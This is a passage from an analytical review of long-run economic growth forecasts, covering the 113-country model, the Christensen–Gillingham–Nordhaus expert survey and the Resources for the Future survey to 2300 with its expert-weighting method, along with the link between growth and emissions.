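|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.13 | 1.87 | 0.92 to 2.72 | 2.04 | 1.06 to 2.96 |
| Prior halved | 0.56 | 1.97 | 1.34 to 2.64 | 2.17 | 1.45 to 2.87 |
| Prior raised by half | 1.69 | 1.75 | 0.53 to 2.88 | 1.95 | 0.69 to 3.11 |
| Only movements slower than 26 years | 1.29 | 1.67 | 0.65 to 2.63 | 1.92 | 0.85 to 2.91 |
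| Movements slower than 10 years | 1.05 | 1.89 | 0.97 to 2.81 | 2.04 | 1.09 to 3.01 |
| Data since 1950 only | 1.37 | 1.84 | 0.86 to 2.75 | 2.05 | 1.03 to 3.02 |

The 67% interval for the global factor is 1.3 points wide with the smaller prior and 2.4 points wide with the larger one. Historical data provide almost no basis for choosing between the two priors. If the local rate did not vary, the interval would be about 0.9 points wide, using the formula for a fixed mean, so judgement about σ_m accounts for roughly half the width of the baseline forecast.

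Going from the smaller prior to the larger one triples the typical size of the swings, which lowers the bottom of the interval by 0.8 points but raises the top by only 0.2. The interval widens unevenly because OECD growth was slow after 1990. If swings are usually small, the slowdown was probably bad luck, and growth should soon be back near its long-run average. Larger swings make it more likely that the slowdown reflects a real fall in the local growth rate, which could last for most of the next century. That lowers the median and offsets much of the widening at the top.

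Müller and colleagues acknowledge that "others might have different priors", and they see an advantage in reducing the disagreement to one number. An economist who thinks that the averages above mostly reflect short-lived shocks would choose a smaller σ_m, while one who gives more weight to episodes like the Industrial Revolution would choose a larger one, possibly above 2.0. The baseline prior assigns zero probability to values above 2.0, so no evidence could raise the estimate past that point. This also limits the chance of explosive growth.

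### Testing the forecasts from 1977, 1987 and 1997

A set of 113 countries provides more independent tests of a long-range forecast than a single economy does, at least for the part of growth specific to each country. Müller and colleagues estimated the model with data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and compared its forecasts with what happened over the next 20, 30 and 40 years, as far as the data allowed.

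They calculated each outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about a quarter of the outcomes should fall in each quarter of the distribution. The last four columns of the table show where countries ended up relative to the global factor.

| Last year of data | Horizon | Percentile of the global factor's outcome | Countries in lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
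|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 20 years | 41 | 57% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| 1977 | 30 years | 38 | 50% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| 1977 | 40 years | 30 | 46% | 17% | 17% | 20% |
| 1987 | 20 years | 30 | 30% | 31% | 22% | 17% |
| 1987 | 30 years | 20 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 19% |
| 1997 | 20 years | 24 | 12% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic. After 20 years, 57% of countries were in the lowest quarter of their forecast distributions, and after 40 years 46% were. The debt crises of the 1980s in Latin America and Africa probably explain part of this. Because countries' economies are linked, many can do badly at once even if the model is right. Allowing for this, a correct model would produce a mismatch as large as the one at 20 years only about 1% of the time. It would produce one as large as the mismatch at 40 years 14% of the time, so the 40-year result is not strong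 evidence of a fault.

The forecasts from 1987 did much better, with close to a quarter of countries in each part of the distribution at 30 years. Those from 1997 were slightly too low, if anything. The method would thus have misled a forecaster in one decade and worked reasonably well in the next two, although the three tests cover the same countries and many of the same years.

The tests are much weaker for the global factor, which matters most for world growth. All six outcomes fell below the median forecast, but none was extreme. The forecast periods also overlap heavily, since three end in 2017 and all six lie within the same 40 years. This is closer to one test than to six, and we can't tell from it whether the chosen σ_m is right for a century. Müller and colleagues also designed the model and chose its priors after looking at the record up to 2017, so no one could have built it in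 1977.

### Other models of many countries

Müller and colleagues describe their model as a generalisation of one that Raftery, Zimmer and colleagues published in 2017 to provide growth forecasts for climate research. In the earlier model, the United States represents the common factor, and its average growth rate is constant apart from a single break in 1973. Each country's position relative to the United States varies around a stable level, independently of other countries'.

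Both simplifications should narrow the forecast for the world. Because the growth rate is constant after 1973, the common factor has no slow swings that could accumulate over a century. Treating countries as independent turns a regional crisis into unrelated bad shocks to individual countries, which good shocks elsewhere mostly offset.

Climate researchers have continued to forecast income country by country. *Long-term probabilistic temperature projections for all locations* combines probabilistic forecasts of population, GDP per capita and carbon emitted per unit of output for 159 countries. *Probabilistic projections of increased heat stress driven by climate change* uses a joint Bayesian model of the same three quantities for 152 countries and cites validation experiments in which the forecasts were well calibrated. Both papers forecast to 2100, but they rely on data from 1960 to 2015,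 which can support tests over a few decades at most. The data also leave out the Depression and the world wars, which are among the few large disruptions in the longer record.

In *The next hundred years of growth and convergence* (2020), Richard Startz estimates a Markov-switching model, in which each country switches at random between catching up with the income of the leading economies and not catching up. He forecasts that world GDP per capita will grow by 2.6% a year for the next hundred years. Much of this growth comes from poorer countries catching up, and much of that catch-up comes from extending the recent growth of China and India.

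After a century, Startz's forecast would leave the average person about 1.8 times as rich as the 113-country model's median growth rate of 2.0% would. His forecast is still inside the joint model's 67% interval. The two models differ mainly in how they treat the recent success of large Asian economies. Startz takes it as evidence that the pattern of convergence has changed, so fast catch-up can continue. In the 113-country model, China has already reached the common level relative to the global factor, and its expected growth advantage has disappeared. Asian growth since the 1970s supports Startz's view, but countries rarely changed their relative positions in the older record, which supports slower convergence.

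*Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* multiplies forecasts by Chang and colleagues of GDP per working-age adult by the projected number of working-age adults in each country. Chang and colleagues found that this method gives smaller errors than forecasting GDP per capita directly. Under this method, an ageing population also lowers income per person even if each worker's output keeps growing at the same rate. The 113-country model has no such link, so ageing can affect its forecasts only to the extent that it has already slowed growth in the data.

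## The survey of growth to 2100 by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked a panel of growth economists to forecast growth from 2010 to 2100, then compared their answers with a statistical forecast. They arrived at a median growth rate in world GDP per capita of 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

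The survey came out of the Modeling Uncertainty Project, a comparison of six climate-economy models. The modellers wanted to know how uncertainty about economic growth, population and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide affected their results, so they needed a probability distribution for each. Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues write in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* that they knew of no systematic, detailed study of the uncertainty about growth to 2100. They also thought the processes behind productivity growth change over time, which makes the historical record less useful on its own.

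### The panel and the questions

*Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (Christensen 2013) describes an unpublished 1995 survey by Nordhaus, in which seven economists forecast growth as far ahead as 2200. Across all their answers, the average median was 2.2% a year and the average quartiles were 1.3% and 3.1%. Christensen's practical lessons for the new survey were that economists may find it easier to think about growth rates than income levels, that the questions need precise definitions, and that outliers may be important. Another survey, from 2002, relied on five experts from a single institution.

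In the summer of 2014 the team began sending its questions to 25 economists. It approached some of the most prominent researchers on growth and asked them to suggest others. The panelists came from around the world, though many were from the United States.

Accounts of the survey differ on the number of respondents. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's slides, *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), give an interim count of 11. A Yale press release, reprinted in ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*, gives 16. Gillingham and colleagues report 13 complete answers for 2010–2100 and "a few incomplete" ones, so the 16 probably includes the incomplete answers. The forecast to 2100 is therefore based on answers from about 13 people, roughly half of those the team approached.

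Each economist gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the average growth rate of GDP per capita for 2010–2050 and for 2010–2100. The survey measured GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices between countries. It covered the world, the United States, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries. In Christensen's plan, the boundaries between the income groups were $2,000 and $30,000 per person in 2007.

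The survey included charts of growth from 1900 to 2000 from two historical datasets. It also had a warm-up section to make the economists aware of overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Other questions covered the effects of good and bad shocks, growth in the following year, the reasoning and sources behind each forecast, and the economists' view of their own expertise.

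### How far the economists disagreed

The Modeling Uncertainty Project fitted a normal distribution to each economist's answers. In a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the five percentiles are μ − 1.28σ, μ − 0.67σ, μ, μ + 0.67σ and μ + 1.28σ. Answers of 1.5%, 2%, 2.5%, 3% and 3.5% would give a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of about 0.77 percentage points, which are exactly the fitted figures for one economist.

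The table lists the first 11 respondents in order of their fitted mean. The last two columns are calculated from the project's figures, and the income column assumes that growth matches the mean.

| Economist | Mean (% a year) | Standard deviation (points) | 80% interval (% a year) | Income in 2100 as a multiple of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.16 | −2.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 3.8 |
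| 7 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 2.09 | −0.5 to 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 2.26 | 1.78 | 0.0 to 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.34 | 0.17 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 2.40 | 1.54 | 0.4 to 4.4 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.77 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 0.77 | 1.6 to 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.16 | 1.2 to 4.2 | 11 |
| 9 | 4.30 | 1.16 | 2.8 to 5.8 | 44 |
| Combined | 2.29 | 1.15 | 0.8 to 3.8 | 7.7 |

Nine of the 11 means lie between 1.5% and 2.7%. The economists disagreed much more about how uncertain growth is. Economist 4's curve gives about one chance in 20,000 that growth will exceed 3%, while economist 6's gives about one in three, although their central forecasts are almost the same. Economist 1's curve gives a 39% chance that the world will be poorer in 2100 than it was in 2010. Economist 9's 80% interval lies entirely above those of economists 4, 5 and 7, so growth will fall outside at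 least one of these four intervals.

Most of the central forecasts are close to the historical average. In the project's data, world growth per person was 1.6% a year in 1900–1925, 1.5% in 1925–1950, 3.3% in 1950–1975 and 2.5% in 1975–2000, which averages 2.2%. The economists may have had independent reasons to expect similar growth in future, or they may have taken the charts as their starting point. However, their combined distribution is wider than the historical swings alone would imply. Its standard deviation is 1.15 points, compared with about 0.8 for the four historical averages, even though an average over 90 years should vary less than one over 25.

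### From many answers to one distribution

To combine the answers, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus averaged the economists' 10th percentiles, then their 25th percentiles and so on, and found the normal distribution closest to the five averages. They also averaged the fitted means and standard deviations. The two methods gave almost the same result, with means of 2.29% and 2.30% and standard deviations of 1.15 and 1.17 points. Both produce a distribution about as wide as the average economist's own, so disagreement between economists adds almost nothing to the width. Other pooling rules would give fatter tails.

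Two or three additional answers could easily change the result. The combined mean was 2.29% in 2015 but 2.06% in Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2016), *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth*. Two new respondents who expected growth of about 0.7% would cause this drop. Among the first 11 respondents, leaving out economist 9 would lower the average from 2.3% to 2.1%, and leaving out economist 1 would raise it to 2.5%.

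The average standard deviation is also sensitive to a few respondents' answers. Across the 13 complete answers, the mean is 1.23 points, the median is 1.01, and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values, is 1.12. Gillingham and colleagues used the trimmed mean in their climate modelling.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus assumed that the economists' answers were independent. This is doubtful, because the economists knew the same literature and saw the same charts, and some joined the panel because a colleague on it had suggested them. If they shared a mistaken assumption about the next century, averaging their answers would not remove it. The survey also did not test whether each economist's 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, so economist 4's confident forecast counted as much as anyone else's.

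The normal shape was chosen partly because it made the climate simulations easier to run. Gillingham and colleagues report that it fits most of the economists' answers closely. The 2015 slides include a formal test of fit, but its results match those from comparing the answers with a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would not show how well the fitted curves match the answers.

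Even a perfect fit would reflect the economists' answers only between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The survey had no question about the 99th percentile or the chance of growth above, say, 10%. Beyond the 90th percentile, the probabilities come from the normal curve and fall very quickly. The curve is also symmetric, so it makes growth three percentage points above the mean as likely as growth three points below it, whether or not any economist believed this.

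### The forecast and its statistical counterpart

A normal distribution with a median of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points has a 90% interval of 0.3% to 3.9%. Income per person in 2100 would be 1.3 times its 2010 level at the bottom of that range, 6.5 times at the median and 31 times at the top. Growth would have about a 20% chance of exceeding 3%, and the world would have about a 3% chance of being poorer in 2100 than in 2010.

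For comparison, Christensen and colleagues made a statistical forecast with Müller and Watson's low-frequency method, which uses only slow movements in past growth. The middle half of the economists' distribution for annual growth runs from 1.4% to 2.9%, and that of the statistical forecast from 1.7% to 2.7%. At these rates, income in 2100 would be 3.5 to 13 times its 2010 level under the economists' forecast and 4.6 to 11 times under the statistical one.

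Gillingham and colleagues describe the two estimates of uncertainty as closely aligned and regard this as useful corroboration. The central estimates agree, but the economists' range is 50% wider than the statistical one. The two sources of evidence are also not fully independent, because the economists had historical growth data in front of them. Their wider range does show that they were not confident of knowing more than could be learned from that data, which would have made their range the narrower of the two.

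The later 113-country model is closer to the survey than this statistical forecast is. Its 67% interval for world growth over a century is 1.1% to 3.0%, and the survey's is 1.0% to 3.2%. But much of the width of the model's interval comes from a prior about how far the underlying growth rate can drift. Economists chose that prior, so the agreement is partly between two sets of economists' judgements.

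Both the survey and the statistical forecast give a much wider range of growth rates than the scenarios that climate researchers were using. Growth in the 263 baseline scenarios that the National Academies examined ranged from 1.1% to 2.5% a year. The survey's distribution puts more than half of its probability outside that range, with 18% below it and 36% above. The five scenarios that the US government adopted in 2010 cover only about one-sixth of the survey's distribution.

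The study also produced forecasts for the United States, China and the three income groups. History is a weaker guide for some of these groups than for the world as a whole. For 1900–1925, the project had data on only three low-income countries, which accounted for 28% of the group's income.

World GDP per capita can also grow more slowly than GDP per capita in most groups of countries. Liu and McKibbin (2025) report that since 1960 income per person has risen nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries, about 4.5-fold in lower-middle-income countries and fourfold in rich countries, while barely changing in the poorest. World GDP per capita has only tripled, because population has grown faster in poorer countries and a rising share of people live where incomes are low. Economists forecasting world growth therefore have to predict where people will live as well as how fast each region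 will grow.

### The chance of exceeding the highest emissions scenario

Christensen and colleagues also concluded that greenhouse gas concentrations have a greater than 35% chance of exceeding those in RCP8.5, the most severe climate scenario available to them. In that scenario, greenhouse gases trap 8.5 watts per square metre more in 2100 than in preindustrial times. Climate researchers had widely used RCP8.5 as a high-end case, so if Christensen and colleagues were right, many studies had left out a large part of the risk.

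Yearly emissions equal population times income per person times emissions per dollar of output. If growth is one standard deviation above the median, at 3.2% a year, income per person in 2100 is 2.6 times what it would be at median growth. Emissions in that year are also 2.6 times as high if population and emissions per dollar are the same in both cases.

Climate-economy models make this calculation in more detail. Gillingham and colleagues had each of six modelling teams run its model 125 times, once for every combination of five rates of economic growth, five rates of population growth and five values of climate sensitivity. The rates of economic growth were the model's own baseline and the rates half a percentage point and one percentage point above and below it. They then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and drew many random values for the three inputs. For economic growth,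 they centred the draws on each model's baseline and took only the standard deviation from the survey. Uncertainty about economic growth affected most results much more than uncertainty about population or climate sensitivity did.

Nearly a fifth of the growth distribution lies above the fastest rate the teams ran, so the formulas extrapolate there. In an early check with one of the models, DICE, the extrapolation exaggerated warming at very high growth rates, because the model's fossil fuels started to run out. This exaggeration matters for the worst outcomes but much less for a 35% probability, which depends on growth only moderately above the baseline.

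A more serious objection is that these are baseline runs, which assume very limited climate policy. In *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), a University of Illinois press release, Christensen made the link between growth and emissions conditional on "the absence of meaningful climate policy". The Yale release gave the 35% figure without that condition. The figure is too high as a forecast, unless governments do almost nothing about climate change for the rest of the century.

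The runs also leave out uncertainty about technology. Gillingham and colleagues had hoped to vary how fast economies reduce their emissions per dollar, but could not find a measure that worked in all six models. Fast growth and cheap clean energy might well arrive together, since both depend on innovation. If so, the high-growth futures would have lower emissions per dollar than in these runs, and fewer of them would pass the RCP8.5 level.

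According to *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, RCP8.5 combined high population growth with low income growth and only modest improvements in energy efficiency. A newer scenario, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level of warming influence with low population growth and high income growth. Fast growth can therefore lead to very high emissions, but only if energy demand and fossil fuel use grow with it.

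According to the same paper, RCP8.5's developers chose it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios that existed in 2007. This did not mean there was a 10% chance of exceeding it, so the 35% estimate did not contradict an earlier probability.

Later work that directly models emissions per dollar of output points to lower emissions. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* gives median forecasts for 2030 of 34 to 36 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, depending on assumptions about fossil fuels. Most of its distribution to 2100 falls within the range that the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters consider likely under current policies. The model excludes emissions from land use and cannot represent a return to dirtier technology, such as replacing nuclear plants with coal, so it probably understates the chance of very high emissions. Even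 so, its results make a probability above 35% for such emissions hard to defend as an unconditional forecast. The growth distribution could still be right, because the less reliable step is inferring emissions from growth.

### Growth since 2010 and forecasts of slower growth

Since 2010, world GDP per capita has grown by roughly 2% a year at purchasing power parity, the measure the economists used. This is close to their median forecast of 2.1%. Growth has been slower at market exchange rates, which give less weight to China and India. Liu and McKibbin cite a tripling of world GDP per capita since 1960, or about 1.8% a year.

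The first 15 years are weak evidence about a 90-year average. Even if growth had averaged only 1% a year from 2010 to 2025, an average of 2.3% over the following 75 years would be enough to reach the survey's median. The economists also answered in 2014 and 2015, when they already knew the growth rates for the first few years.

Many other forecasters expect slower growth. In *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, Liu and McKibbin review existing projections and find general agreement that world growth per person will continue to slow in the coming decades. The reasons include ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education levels. The projections are similar for advanced economies but differ widely for developing regions, where most of the world's people live.

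Professional forecasters have made similar revisions over shorter horizons. In *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara study forecasts made between 1998 and 2018 for growth six to ten years ahead in 38 economies. Forecasters steadily lowered their expectations after the 2008 financial crisis, even though technology was changing rapidly.

In the long-run model in *Modeling transformational policy pathways on low growth and negative growth scenarios*, total world output grows by 2.3% a year until 2030 and then by less than 2% for the rest of the century. The model's population passes ten billion around 2050, so output per person would grow even more slowly for several decades. These figures are at market exchange rates, which is part of the reason they are lower than the survey's.

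Other critics object to the low end of the standard climate scenarios. *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* argues that even the slowest growth in these scenarios is too optimistic, because they assume that poor countries will catch up and that no major disruption will interrupt growth. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Common climate impact assessments underestimate future vulnerability* lists some of the missing disruptions, including commodity price shocks, political instability and armed conflict. All are more common in poor countries, which are also the most vulnerable to climate change.

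This criticism supports the survey's wide range but draws attention to its low end. In the Yale press release, Kenneth Gillingham called it worrying that very high growth was more likely than climate scientists had assumed. The distribution makes very low growth just as likely, and people would then have less money to protect themselves from a changing climate. A slowdown of the kind that most recent projections describe would not surprise the panel as a whole, since growth of 1.5% a year for the whole period is at about the 29th percentile of the survey's distribution.

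## The Resources for the Future survey of growth to 2300

The social cost of carbon depends on growth up to 2300, but the survey by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus stopped at 2100 and weighted every economist's answers equally. For its Economic Growth Survey in 2019 and 2020, the research institute Resources for the Future asked economists about growth up to 2300 and tested how well each one could judge uncertainty. The combined answers give a 98% chance that income per person in the OECD will grow by between −0.6% and 4.4% a year on average until 2300.

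### The panel and the interviews

Rennert and colleagues list the ten participants, who were recommended by their peers, as Robert Gordon, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Chad Jones, Melissa Dell, Lant Pritchett, Pietro Peretto, Mun Ho, Dominique van der Mensbrugghe and Jean Chateau. The panel included economists with very different views about technology. Gordon is known for arguing that the great inventions of the century before 1970 boosted growth in a way that is unlikely to be repeated, while Brynjolfsson has been much more optimistic about digital technology.

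The institute had planned to interview about 15 people. Earlier studies with the same method suggest that a panel needs at least six experts and gains little from more than 20.

Each economist had a video interview of about two hours. It began with four practice questions, followed by the answers, to make the economists aware of overconfidence and other biases. They then had to answer 11 test questions with known answers without looking anything up. In the last part, they could consult outside sources as they gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for OECD GDP per capita in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

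The most extreme percentiles requested in the earlier survey were the 10th and 90th, so a normal curve determined its tails. In this survey, the economists had to consider outcomes with a one-in-a-hundred chance. They also had to explain what kind of future would produce their numbers and choose the main causes of very low and very high growth from a list that they could add to.

The survey asked for income levels, but many economists prefer to think in growth rates, so the institute provided a spreadsheet that converted between the two. Growth of 1% a year from 2020 would make people 16 times as rich by 2300, and 2% would make them about 256 times as rich. The spreadsheet also showed OECD income and growth from 1915 to 2014.

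The forecasts cover the OECD as a whole because there was no time to ask about every country, and because the economists would have found it hard to describe how countries' growth is linked. The 113-country model could supply those details.

The institute asked the economists to leave out the effects of future climate change and of policies to limit it. In the *General Discussion* (2021) published with the paper, Kevin Rennert explains that the climate-economy model calculates climate damage and subtracts it from growth, so including the damage in the forecasts would count it twice. To help the economists exclude these effects, the survey described a thought experiment in which rising carbon dioxide turns out to have no effect on the climate. Only two of the ten economists changed their numbers, and the changes were mostly small. Several others said that climate change was a major reason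 for their low-growth percentiles, but that they couldn't separate it from everything else.

### How the classical model scores experts

The survey used the "classical model" of expert judgement, which Roger Cooke, one of the paper's authors, developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and uses test questions to check whether the expert's stated probabilities are believable.

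For each test question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

The statistical accuracy score measures how well the results match these percentages. With n questions, the mismatch is

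2n Σ s_k ln(s_k/p_k)

where s_k is the share of true answers in bin k, p_k is the expected share and the sum runs over the four bins. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. High scores are good.

With 11 questions, an expert scores 0.71 if one true answer falls outside the 90% range and the other ten are split evenly around the median. If all 11 answers fall inside the range, with five on one side of the median and six on the other, the score is 0.49, because ranges that always contain the answer may be too wide. If five true answers fall below the expert's 5th percentile and the other six are split evenly around the median, the score is 0.001.

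Experts could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst chooses an interval that contains the true answer and all the experts' percentiles. Informativeness is then

Σ p_k ln(p_k/r_k)

where r_k is the share of the interval that bin k covers. On an interval from 0 to 10, an expert with percentiles of 4, 5 and 6 scores 1.15, and one with percentiles of 3, 5 and 7 scores 0.55. Doubling the width of the range therefore roughly halves the score. The expert's overall informativeness is the average across all the questions.

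An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a chosen threshold get no weight. Under this rule, experts get the highest expected score in the long run by stating what they believe.

The table gives the scores for the growth survey. It covers nine experts because one chose not to answer the test questions. The institute has not published which scores belong to whom.

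| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.894 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 15% |
| 6 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 23% |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.087 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | 0 |
| Performance-weighted combination | 0.492 | 0.457 | |
| Equally weighted combination | 0.370 | 0.266 | |

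Six of the nine experts passed the 5% threshold, an unusually high share. In 49 earlier studies with this method, 75% of the 530 experts failed. Accuracy scores in the table vary more than 2,000-fold and informativeness scores only about fourfold, so accuracy determines who is excluded. Both scores affect the weights of the six who passed. Expert 6 was less accurate than expert 2 but received slightly more weight for giving narrower ranges. Experts 1, 2 and 6 together have about three-quarters of the total weight.

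The theory behind the method does not specify the threshold. A common approach is to choose the threshold that gives the combination the best score, but here that would have given all the weight to expert 1. Rennert and colleagues instead used the conventional 5% threshold, which made the combination much less dependent on any one expert. When they removed each expert in turn, the combination changed much less than the experts differed from one another.

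To combine the forecasts, Rennert and colleagues took a weighted average of the probabilities that the experts gave to each outcome. For any income level x, the combined probability of an income below x is

F(x) = Σ w_i F_i(x)

where w_i is the weight of expert i and F_i(x) is that expert's own probability. They also calculated a version with equal weights.

The earlier survey by Christensen and colleagues averaged the economists' percentiles instead, which can hide disagreement. If one economist's 90% range for growth is 1% to 2% and another's is 3% to 4%, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 2% to 3%, which both economists consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.9%, if both distributions are normal. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against averaging percentiles and find that it causes larger prediction errors with equal weights than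 with weights based on the experts' performance.

To get a full distribution for each expert, Rennert and colleagues fitted a Johnson SU distribution to the logarithms of the five income percentiles for each year. This distribution has four adjustable parameters, so unlike a normal distribution it can be asymmetric and have fat tails. The economists gave no percentiles below the 1st or above the 99th, so the probabilities there come from the shape of the fitted curve.

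### What the test questions measure

For six of the test questions, the economists estimated the average growth rate of total GDP from 1980 to 2017, and how much growth varied from year to year, in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Another question was about the average error in the Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts for the United States. The remaining four covered the cost of starting a business and the time needed to enforce a contract, in poor countries and in rich ones. Most questions came with a related figure as a reference point. Before estimating China's growth, for example, the economists learned that world GDP had grown by 2.86% a year over the same period.

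The test questions measure whether economists know how well they remember or can work out facts about the recent past, which is not much like predicting income in 2100. A person could be good at this and still overlook a technology or a disaster that changes growth in the next century. Mistakes on the questions about China and business licences are also largely unrelated, whereas an unexpected event in the next century could make the whole panel wrong in the same direction. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Mar Reguant (2021) points out that the experts had to forecast a process that nobody has observed.

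The classical model assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the forecast questions. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) explain that this is more plausible when the test questions are about the same subject as the forecast and have answers that only become known after the interview. They treat questions about past facts in a neighbouring subject as a last resort. All 11 test questions in the growth survey were about the past. Those on regional growth are close to the subject of the forecast, but the four on business costs and contracts seem to be of the last-resort kind.

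Hanea and Nane also recommend asking the test questions in the same format as the real ones, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite studies in which people who were better at judging the uncertainty of single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. In the growth survey, the test questions asked for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, while the forecasts also included the 1st and 99th, so the scores don't directly show whether the economists were good at judging one-in-a-hundred outcomes. Eleven questions would be too few to test this anyway, because all eleven true answers would usually fall between a well-calibrated expert's 1st and 99th percentiles.

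The small number of questions also makes the weights unstable. Expert 1's score of 0.706 means that one true answer fell outside the expert's 90% range. If a second had fallen outside on the same side, the score would have dropped to about 0.31, and the expert's weight would have fallen from 30% to about 16%. Rennert and colleagues say that the difference between accuracy scores of 0.4 and 0.5 is unimportant, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.008 matters. The test is therefore better at identifying poor judges of uncertainty than at ranking good ones, but the weights also depend on score differences among the good ones.

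Rennert and colleagues checked whether the differences between experts could be due to chance. They created 1,000 shuffled panels by randomly reassigning the nine answers to each question among the experts, then recalculated the scores. The real panel's informativeness scores varied more than those of any shuffled panel, so some economists consistently gave narrower ranges than others. But its accuracy scores varied more than those of only 31% of the shuffled panels. Rennert and colleagues conclude that chance does not explain the differences in performance, but the evidence for this in the growth survey is weak for accuracy.

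The main argument for testing experts is that many judge uncertainty poorly, and their reputations do not reveal which ones. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. Overall, combinations that weighted experts by their performance were more accurate and more informative than those that weighted them equally.

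This advantage is less clear when analysts use some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Equal weighting then had better statistical accuracy across the 33 applications. Even when analysts used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting was only about three-quarters as accurate as equal weighting. Performance weighting usually gives narrower ranges, so the choice between the methods depends partly on how much accuracy a user would give up for precision.

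Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some researchers in the field reject the classical model. Cooke replies that the model satisfies reasonable conditions for a scientific way of combining opinions, and that anyone who rejects it should say which further condition it violates. Hanea and Nane know of no critic who has done so. But even if the method is fair and transparent, experts' performance on its test questions may not predict their skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2300.

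The choice of weights had a limited effect on the growth survey's central forecast. The equally weighted median was higher than the performance-weighted one at all four dates, but the gap shrank over time and had almost disappeared by 2300.

### What the economists expected

Most of the economists' median forecasts were for slower growth than in the past hundred years. Both combined distributions had lower medians than the 113-country model at every date, and by 2300 the difference was large.

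The economists disagreed more about the uncertainty. Some of the widest ranges came from those who explicitly considered events with no historical precedent or only a partial one. Even so, both combined distributions were narrower than the model's at every date. This is surprising, since the National Academies had wanted experts to look beyond the historical record.

The 1st and 99th percentiles of the combined distribution for 2020 to 2300 were −0.6% and 4.4% a year. Over 280 years, income per person would fall to less than a fifth of today's level at the lower rate and rise to about 170,000 times today's level at the higher one. In Rennert and colleagues' summary, the economists viewed sustained growth above 4%, or even slightly below zero, as "highly unlikely but not impossible".

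Reguant describes the economists' beliefs about growth as a fairly symmetric bell shape centred on roughly 2%. This is reasonable for the middle of the distribution, but the upper tail is longer than a normal curve's. In the performance-weighted distribution, the 99.5th percentile is 5.1%, while a normal curve with a similar median and a 99th percentile of 4.4% would reach only about 4.7%. The lower tail is closer to normal, with a 0.5th percentile of −0.88%. It isn't clear how much of the upper tail's extra length reflects the economists' beliefs and how much comes from the fitted curves, because the economists were not asked about anything beyond the 99th percentile.

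Rapid technological progress was the most common explanation for very high growth, followed by regional cooperation and advances in medicine. For very low growth, the economists most often chose climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. Because they chose climate change despite being asked to leave it out, the bottom of the distribution probably still includes some climate damage, which a climate-economy model would count again.

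Many of the economists also expected breakthroughs in clean energy to cut emissions dramatically, which implies lower emissions in richer futures. Reguant notes that this seems to conflict with a separate survey, in which emissions experts appeared to associate faster growth with higher emissions, at least until 2050. Reguant sees such conflicts as a risk of asking different people about quantities that depend on each other.

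### The excluded expert

The final results leave out one economist's forecasts. According to a footnote in Rennert and colleagues, that person's percentiles allowed for events that would end civilisation. The team considered such events outside the scope of the survey and incompatible with the assumptions of US federal policy analysis. It also found that these answers "unreasonably distorted" the combined distributions towards extreme values.

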